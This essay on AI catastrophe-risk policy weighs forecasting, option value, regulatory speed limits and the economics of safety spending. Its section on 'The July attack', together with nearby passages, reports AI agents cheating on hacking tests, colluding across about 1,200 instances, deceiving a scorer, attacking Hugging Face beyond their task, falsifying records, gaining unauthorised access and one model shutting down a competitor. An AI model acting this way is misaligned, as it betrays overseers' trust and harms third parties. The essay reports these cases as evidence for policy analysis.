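The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think states should not base policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they point out that people usually trust a probability because it is based on past cases, as when an insurer counts accidents, or on a theory, as when an astronomer works out an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases and no such theory, so they rely on personal judgment alone.

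A good track record doesn't help much either, because rare events happen too seldom to test forecasts well. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none happens. There was a 37% chance of that result even if every forecast was right, so it hardly counts against the forecaster. We would also expect that result if the true chance of each disaster was one in a million, so it does little to show whether the forecasts were accurate.

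Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a liberal state owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number based on somebody's intuition doesn't provide one.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (industry slang for the probability of catastrophe) similarly complains that people quote probabilities without examining how the disaster would happen. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but thought AI might cause extinction by secretly producing enormous amounts of greenhouse gases. The article reasonably questions why an AI that could commandeer so much industry could not also make more warheads. It also objects to using extinction as the standard, since a nuclear war that killed a billion people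 would already be unthinkable.

The usual reply is that a government that declines to state a probability still acts on one. In the earlier table, where proceeding scores 100 if AI is safe and −1,000 if it is hazardous, letting developers proceed beats a prohibition only if the chance of hazard is below about 9%. A government that calls every estimate worthless and then lets them proceed is acting as if the chance were lower than that, and it has no better grounds for doing so than its opponents have for assuming 20%.

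This reply works against anyone who argues that states should leave the companies alone because nobody knows the odds. It has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. Requiring companies to disclose dangerous incidents fits that description, but an indefinite prohibition doesn't. So their argument, like Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, favors cheap restrictions over expensive ones unless better evidence emerges.

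### The July attack

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated it at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

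On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Some exercises happened to be impossible, and agents stuck on those began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for installing software, and they turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

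Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes. But they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also read the record of each agent's actions to see how it had obtained the code, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, always on a small scale.

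METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days on site, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact what they wrote. There was so much material that the team had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the investigation's scope. METR also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

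Breakthrough Journal accepts most of these facts but denies that they point to catastrophe. In its account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then switched off its commercial safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a badly secured test environment. Test pilots push prototypes to extremes to find out where they fail, and nobody concludes from this that airliners are about to crash. Four other incidents fit this account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that they all happened while evaluators were deliberately running Claude models without cyber safeguards. In three, the models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and in the fourth, a model took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

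How far such an incident should move a government's estimate depends on how much more likely the incident is if advanced AI is hazardous than if it is safe. Suppose the government starts at 5% and judges the incident twice as likely in the hazardous case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then raises the estimate to about 9.5%. If the incident is equally likely either way, the estimate should not change, which is roughly Breakthrough Journal's position.

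This position is too reassuring. Training that rewards undetected cheating and a test environment that fails to contain the system are faults in how a leading company makes its systems, and they would not disappear in real-world conditions. Breakthrough Journal is right that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer didn't intend) in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. But if a system escaped human control, it might well do so inside the company, before anyone sold it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophe from customers' use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with catastrophe from use inside the company.

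The attack therefore shows that current agents can cooperate against their instructions on a large scale. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments. The attack is much weaker evidence that people could permanently lose control of AI agents, because the agents involved were trying to pass a test and their activity died down after many of their runs ended.

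### What the companies' own assessments can support

In a report published in August, Anthropic argues directly that the risk is low. It claims that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also acknowledges that the argument could fail if, for example, models hide more than Anthropic thinks, recognise more often that they are being tested, or change their behaviour suddenly as they grow. According to the Japanese trade press (ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*), Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of behaviour in controlled tests, including one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

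In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they had much less confidence in the reasoning. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and training reassured them less, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

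A government should care as much about why the risk is low as about the verdict. Working safeguards may keep the risk low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models are too weak, it will stay low only until they get stronger. The review is fairly weak evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

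METR had more access when it studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low catastrophic risk from models that automate research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for the review, Mother Jones reports. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

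Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate the July attack, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra sees no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine its overseers. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. If so, a government would learn very little from another year of good scores.

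### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, written by nearly a hundred experts and backed by some 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities can jump before scientists have studied the risks that come with them. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared or too late to do anything about the danger.

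Strong evidence could also come in the form of a disaster. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a Financial Times column republished in the Irish Times, describes three possible outcomes if governments do little. The fears may prove exaggerated. A disaster that people survive may frighten them into regulating, much as Britain began to regulate medicines in the 1960s after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Or the disaster that finally convinces everyone may leave no chance to regulate afterwards. Waiting does no harm in the first case and can be a tolerable policy in the second, though cruel to the victims. In the third it is fatal, and a government can't tell beforehand which case it is in.

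The Safety Report describes a partial solution, in which companies or governments decide in advance what they will do if certain warning signs appear. This saves time because they have already settled on a response when the evidence arrives. But somebody still has to recognise the warning signs, which can be difficult. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only say it was plausible that the company's models had crossed its threshold.

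### What waiting is worth

Economists use option value to measure the benefit of waiting. It is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it comes from being able to act differently depending on what one learns.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of being safe, in which case launching it brings society a gain of 100, and a 5% chance of being hazardous, in which case launching it brings a loss of 1,000. Launching now is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. If the government delays the launch, the gain from a safe system falls by a fifth, to 80. If scientists learn for certain during the delay whether the system is safe, the government launches it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 80 = 76 on average. If they learn nothing and the launch goes ahead anyway, the risk is unchanged and waiting is worth only 76 − 50 = 26.

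So the same delay either adds 31 or throws away 19, and the only difference is whether anyone learns something.

Real delays would fall between these extremes. If tests during the delay catch a hazardous system with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 26 + 50*d*. This is more than the 45 from launching now when *d* is above 38%. False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If tests catch 60% of hazardous systems and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, waiting is worth about 48, which is still better than launching now. If they wrongly block 20% of safe ones, waiting is worth about 41, and launching now is better.

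Whether to wait also depends on the initial probability that the system is hazardous. If the delay would show for certain whether it is, waiting is better than launching now once that probability is above about 2%. The median researcher in the 2023 survey was above 2% and the median superforecaster well below it, so with these stakes they would disagree even about a delay that was certain to resolve the question. If the delay would reveal nothing, waiting and then launching is worse than launching now, whatever the probability of hazard. But launching now has a negative expected value when that probability is above 9.1%, so after the incident that raised a 5% estimate to 9.5%, the government should hold the system back even if it expected to learn nothing more.

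These sums suggest that governments should work hard to raise *d*. Even a test that catches only one hazardous system in ten would raise the value of launching now from 45 to 50, if it were free, instant and gave no false alarms. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, base a policy on this idea. They want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating much. Companies would report what they know, whistleblowers would have legal protection, officials would learn to test advanced models, and legal definitions would be easy to update. They argue that such capacity takes years to build, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late.

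This is the strongest argument for a government that is unsure what to believe, because good information is useful to both optimists and pessimists. Winter and Bullock oversell it a little when they call the burden on companies negligible, since a compulsory test before release could delay a product by months. They also assume that benefits will probably outweigh risks and that a well-informed government would act in time. Someone who expects the decisive event to happen inside a laboratory within months has reason to doubt that the government would.

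### Does waiting teach, or does using?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed option value in nature conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a planner deciding whether to develop a wild area. The planner can't undo development but can postpone it, and will know more later about what the wilderness is worth. Arrow and Fisher proved that the planner's calculation has to include the value of being able to respond to that later information, which development destroys. A positive balance based on today's best guess is therefore not enough to justify developing, even for a planner who is not averse to risk. In the AI example, the option value is 50, the difference between waiting with learning (76) and waiting without it (26).

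Their result depends on the planner being able to reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to build. With AI, a decision to wait is only partly reversible. A government can lift a restriction, but doing so may not bring back a laboratory that has moved abroad, and it cannot undo the deaths of patients during the delay.

In *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2003), Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich found that the prospect of better science can be a reason for either more or less caution now. They were examining whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle, which they read as the claim that a society should take less risk now if it expects better science later. Irreversibility supports this claim. But a society that expects to understand the danger soon can also expect to handle it better, which makes some risk today more acceptable.

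Which effect is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier, Treich and Bruno Jullien showed this in 2000 with a model in which people consume something that leaves a lasting pollutant. Leaving irreversibility aside, the prospect of learning justifies more caution only if "prudence", which measures how much more people save when the future becomes riskier, is more than twice risk aversion. In the formula economists most often use for attitudes to risk, this condition holds only if people are less risk-averse than economists usually assume. Uncertainty and the prospect of learning therefore justify precaution only when combined with irreversibility or unusual preferences.

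Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to technologies such as AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity growth across many sectors but may cause great damage, and some sectors that adopt it can't easily go back. Society learns about the danger over time, whether or not it uses the technology. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster as reassuring evidence builds up. The model also implies that faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because there is more to lose. Without regulation, firms adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage.

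Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), changes one assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If regulators discover harms only by watching people use AI, they learn nothing by delaying, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner, while there is still time to respond. The argument is stronger if society can withdraw the technology when it turns out badly.

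This works when a smaller release does proportionately less harm. In the earlier example, suppose the government lets a tenth of the users have the system during the delay, and this reveals whether it is safe. If it is safe, society gets a tenth of the benefit it would otherwise have lost, so the gain is 82 instead of 80. If it is hazardous and the harm is also a tenth as large, the loss is 100. The trial is then worth 0.95 × 82 − 0.05 × 100, or about 73, far more than launching at once. But if a hazardous system can do all its damage from a small trial, the loss is 1,000 and the trial is worth only about 28. Biased medical advice does less harm when fewer people use it, but a system could permanently escape human control even during a small trial, so Gans's argument fails for the danger where it would be most useful.

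Experience with frontier AI partly supports both views. People learned that hundreds of agents could organise themselves on an improvised message board only because the agents were running. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the summer's incidents, so the lesson had some effect. But METR needed weeks after the attack to reconstruct a few days of agent activity. More use doesn't necessarily bring more understanding when systems produce evidence faster than people can read it.

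### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model what a firm and its regulator learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. The technology is either good or bad for society. At each date the firm decides how far to scale it up, and it can't scale back down. What the firm and regulator learn by waiting may also change how they interpret what they learned by scaling, as when a side effect takes years to show.

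The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is, because it captures an outsized share of big gains or escapes part of the big losses. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how willing it is to gamble. It can use taxes, subsidies, fixed ceilings or any combination, and it wants the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever those unknowns turn out to be. This is close to maximin, but applied to uncertainty about the firm's knowledge and motives rather than about the technology.

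Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" provides that guarantee. At each date, the regulator caps how far the firm may scale up. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with its current information, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the firm does as it likes and pays nothing.

If the firm knew nothing the regulator didn't, the regulator could do no better than to steer the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit always does at least as well. If the firm goes up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have a private reason to be careful, and because it is more willing to gamble than society is, anything too risky for the firm is also too risky for society. The regulator therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without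 having to extract it.

Their other theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Many rules look good when announced but later give the government a reason to change them, and firms that expect the change act on that expectation. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, at every later point, no alternative would do at least as well against every possible kind of firm and better against some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and offers the best guarantee. A scheme that also taxes firms below the cap may offer the same guarantee at the start, but the regulator would eventually want to revise the tax. Time-consistency matters for governments because a parliament can't bind its successors.

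The result gives pacing a firmer basis than the general idea that slower is safer. It also explains why the limit has to move, since regulators couldn't loosen a permanent ceiling after good news or tighten a fixed timetable after bad news such as the July attack on Hugging Face. The result doesn't show that regulators should slow AI down today. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, since more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The attack came a month later. By their own reasoning it is new evidence, and a regulator with an adaptive limit would have had to consider tightening that limit.

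The guarantee protects the regulator only against ignorance about the firm. The right cap still depends on the starting probability that the technology is bad, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty. A regulator who starts from 0.38% and one who starts from 5% could both follow the theorem and set very different caps. The regulator also has to observe the technology's "level" accurately and enforce the cap without fail. For AI, the level might mean computing power, measured capability or the number of agents at work, and these can grow at different rates.

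The model contains one firm and one regulator, so it leaves out competitors that could overtake the firm while it obeys the limit and rival states that refuse to set one. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Even a regulator with no rivals and a trustworthy probability would still need to weigh the benefits of going faster against the harm it might do before choosing a limit.

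## How much forgone benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe worth?

When governments decide how safe to make a road or a water supply, they weigh money against the risk of death. They express both in money by using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so analysts value a statistical life at $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure. Because it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, it doesn't measure what they would accept in exchange for certain death.

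The Stanford economist Jones (2025) used this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* to work out what a lower risk from AI is worth. Catastrophe here means human extinction, because the economic models cover that but not a permanent loss of control that people survive.

### Paying for safety research

Someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to remove a 1% chance of dying. This is more than a year's US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps 40 more years of life, and people could make it in instalments. If the danger will arrive within two decades, they would pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%. If it will arrive within one decade, the annual payment doubles.

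Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Americans cut back so much in response that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. By comparison, spending 5% of GDP a year to address a 1% risk doesn't look excessive. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. The cases also differ because people who stayed at home in 2020 understood how this lowered the risk, whereas nobody can say how much safety a dollar of AI research buys.

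The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a fixed period, after which humanity either survives or doesn't. Spending *x* lowers the chance of extinction to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the chance of catastrophe with no spending on safety, φ is the share of that chance that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as spending rises. The first dollars reduce the risk the most, and the person should stop when another dollar spent on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

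In the baseline case, a 1% risk of extinction arrives in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American per year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones's answer changes a lot when he varies one assumption at a time. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if either the risk or the value of a life is halved, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 23.2% if the risk is doubled. He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The average was 8.1% of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero.

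Those zeros come from cases where the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. As a rough guide, the first dollar is worth spending only if the product of three numbers is above 1. In the baseline, these are 0.5 (the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate), 10 (the years available) and 0.6 (the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, in years of GDP), which gives a product of 3. If the risk were a tenth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1 and no spending would be justified. The break-even risk is about 0.33%. The median superforecaster's estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38%, though it covered the period to 2100 rather than a single decade.

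Jones has no data on how effective spending is, so he tries assumptions ranging from useless to almost completely effective. Effectiveness may also depend on how much is spent, because safety research needs skilled people and access to advanced models, and trillions of dollars could not quickly buy more of either. His results are therefore stronger evidence for spending more than a trivial amount than for spending anywhere near 15.8%.

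### Giving up growth

That model assumes that companies will develop AI and covers only how much to spend on making it safer. A rule that slows AI development, by contrast, may reduce today's income only slightly, but it delays higher incomes and better medicine. Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), examines how much risk those gains would justify.

Jones considers a case in which AI raises consumption by 10% for every year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up", but they illustrate the trade-off. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six times annual consumption, or 6%, and a gain of 10%, so society should continue. As people get richer,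 a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. Once it is worth ten times annual consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich when γ is 1, and a quarter as much when γ is 2. With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start in either case, because the expected loss from the first year's risk, valued at 12%, would exceed the 10% gain.

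Jones also considers a single gamble, taken when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each of three possible rewards.

| Loss of value of extra consumption | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (γ just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Fastest (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

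Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has an upper limit, however much people consume. On Jones's figures, with γ at 2, the average American already enjoys six-sevenths of that maximum. The limit doesn't apply to gains from longer life. Halving the death rate in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people who accept a chance of extinction in return are taking on one risk of death to reduce their risk of dying from other causes.

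So the economic case for accepting a large risk depends mainly on medical benefits, and much less on wealth. A government that restricted general-purpose systems but let medical AI continue could give up a lot of GDP and still keep most of the benefits that count in this calculation, provided the medical tools work without the general systems.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that faster growth is worth much less when γ is above 1. They caution that there is no strong reason to assume, as both they and Jones do, that the same number describes how an individual values consumption over time and how willing humanity is to risk extinction.

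Jones compares having AI with never having it, but most proposed restrictions would only delay it. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk is still falling. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found that a pause is best in some cases.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, takes the medical argument furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. His simplest rule is to launch if

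(1 − *p*) × life expectancy after > life expectancy before

where *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Without superintelligence, he gives people an average of 40 more years, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes that everyone's death rate could stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching raises life expectancy as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

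That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, which Bostrom says in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he picked "somewhat arbitrarily" as an illustration. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The rule compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow for delay, and their conclusions are less extreme. In these models, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, but safety research lowers the risk of launching by a fixed percentage each year. This table gives the best delay for some of his cases.

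| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls (0.105 for a yearly fall of 10%). In the model, launch happens when the risk reaches 3.4% if it falls by 50% a year, 19% if it falls by 10%, and 69% if it falls by 1%. When safety research is slow, launch happens at a very high risk because waiting for better odds would take longer than most people have left to live.

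The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for short delays. It treats people of every age as equally likely to die, but about half the people alive today are under 31, and most of them will live for decades. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk reaches about 6%, rather than 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best delay would be several years rather than eight months. The error matters less for long delays, because the people now alive will be older and their death rate higher.

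Reasonable assumptions about how much people value later years can also lead to very different results. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, the best choice is to wait a little over four years.

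In a more detailed version, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. Risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the following year, then more slowly. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is usually to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it.

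This conclusion depends on rates that Bostrom assumes without measurements. It also requires the finished system to stay harmless while people study it. But a system can do damage before anyone decides to launch it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did during a test. Bostrom does not present the plan as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or become a permanent ban.

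### Consent and the 97%

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would find the question mad and would not answer even 1%. Jan Kulveit similarly objects in the online discussion that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that counting their own years of life captures neither.

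Bostrom replies that he is working out what one moral view implies, without claiming that it is the whole truth. Häggström anticipated this reply and calls it a "deniability clause". On family feeling, Bostrom notes that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would gain from an early launch. On consent, he answers that a patient who will make the final decision may still want an analysis of the trade-offs.

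A mathematical paper can legitimately be defended on the grounds that it only does the calculations, but that doesn't justify the comparison with surgery. A patient who consents to surgery accepts a risk to their own life, whereas launching a frontier AI system would also endanger everyone who refused.

Another objection in the discussion starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets *p* stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His rule would then approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years, more than the 40 people could otherwise expect. Bostrom answers that the rule shows only what raises average life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading. The rule ignores inequality between those who die and those who live, and killing a random part of the population may differ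 morally from letting technology advance. The critic responds that for anyone who cares at all about the future, a 97% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 97% of people, since survivors could rebuild.

On Bostrom's answer, the arithmetic still holds, but the rule no longer works as a test of policy. If a higher average doesn't justify mass killing, it can't by itself justify a launch. There is also little moral difference between killing people and letting technology advance when a government authorises a launch it expects to be lethal. The objection is weaker at low risks, because societies expose people to small dangers for the general good, for example by allowing traffic.

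Bostrom may also credit superintelligence with years of life that people could gain without it. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from other research could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. One participant in the discussion complains, with some justification, that this leaves out the main alternative to gambling on superintelligence.

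### When future generations count

Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, on which people who never come to exist lose nothing. An impersonal view also counts the lives that extinction would prevent, which changes the calculation enormously.

How much risk reduction would justify a delay depends heavily on whether future generations count. If only the 8 billion or so people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would mean missing the chance to prevent at most 62 million deaths, the number that occur in that year, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 points. If ten future generations of the same size count equally, one percentage point equals 880 million expected lives lost. The harm from delay hardly changes, because people born later would still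 get the benefits, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.07 points.

Even slight concern for later generations justifies a longer delay and more spending. One participant in the online discussion reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of the future. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%. In Jones's model, adding a single future generation raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

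Placing more weight on the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption as the reward, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones gets this increase because he compares AI now with no AI ever. If a delay only postpones the longer lives, later generations lose very little.

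A better argument for speed is that delay prolongs other dangers. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth might shorten that period. For AI, this argument works only if the danger passes once society is richer and the faster growth doesn't come from building the dangerous systems sooner.

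### Infinite expected losses

All these calculations multiply a probability by a finite loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2008) argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no limit.

Suppose there is a one-in-two chance of losing 2, a one-in-four chance of losing 4, a one-in-eight chance of losing 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite, even though the huge losses are very unlikely. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If the probabilities fell by three-quarters at each step instead of by half, the tail would be thinner and the expected loss would be only 2.

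Weitzman's main example was the climate. Scientists have limited data on how the climate system works, and he showed that this uncertainty fattens the tail of the probability distribution even after they have learned all they can from the data. If wellbeing also falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected loss can become infinite. This result, his dismal theorem, implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the danger slightly.

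The economist Nordhaus (2010) accepts that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down where the theorem applies, but stresses that it applies only under limited conditions. Any ceiling on the loss makes the expected loss finite. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone now alive, and each life is worth $10 million (poorer countries use lower values), the loss is about $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of that outcome is an expected loss of only $80 million.

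So extinction doesn't by itself make the expected loss from AI infinite. The theorem would matter if the loss had no ceiling, perhaps because there is no limit to the number of future people or because some outcomes are much worse than death. Even then it would give a government little guidance. Some chance of extinction remains under a prohibition, so the expected loss would be infinite with or without one. The government couldn't rank the two options by comparing expected losses, which would result in the paralysis that Sunstein complained of.

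Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular mathematics. His basic point about extremes applies to AI. When Jones raises the highest risk in his simulations from 2% to 10%, a change in assumption rather than evidence, average spending rises from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%.

### What anyone has measured

Of all the inputs, economists know most about the value of a life, because they can study what people pay for safer cars or how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. Halving this value roughly halves Jones's baseline spending. But the choices economists study involve small risks to individuals. Jones points out that his method treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would consider extinction worse.

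Economists also have evidence about γ from how people save and handle financial risk. That evidence comes from ordinary changes in income, but nobody has observed how people weigh a 55-fold rise in living standards against the risk of the world ending.

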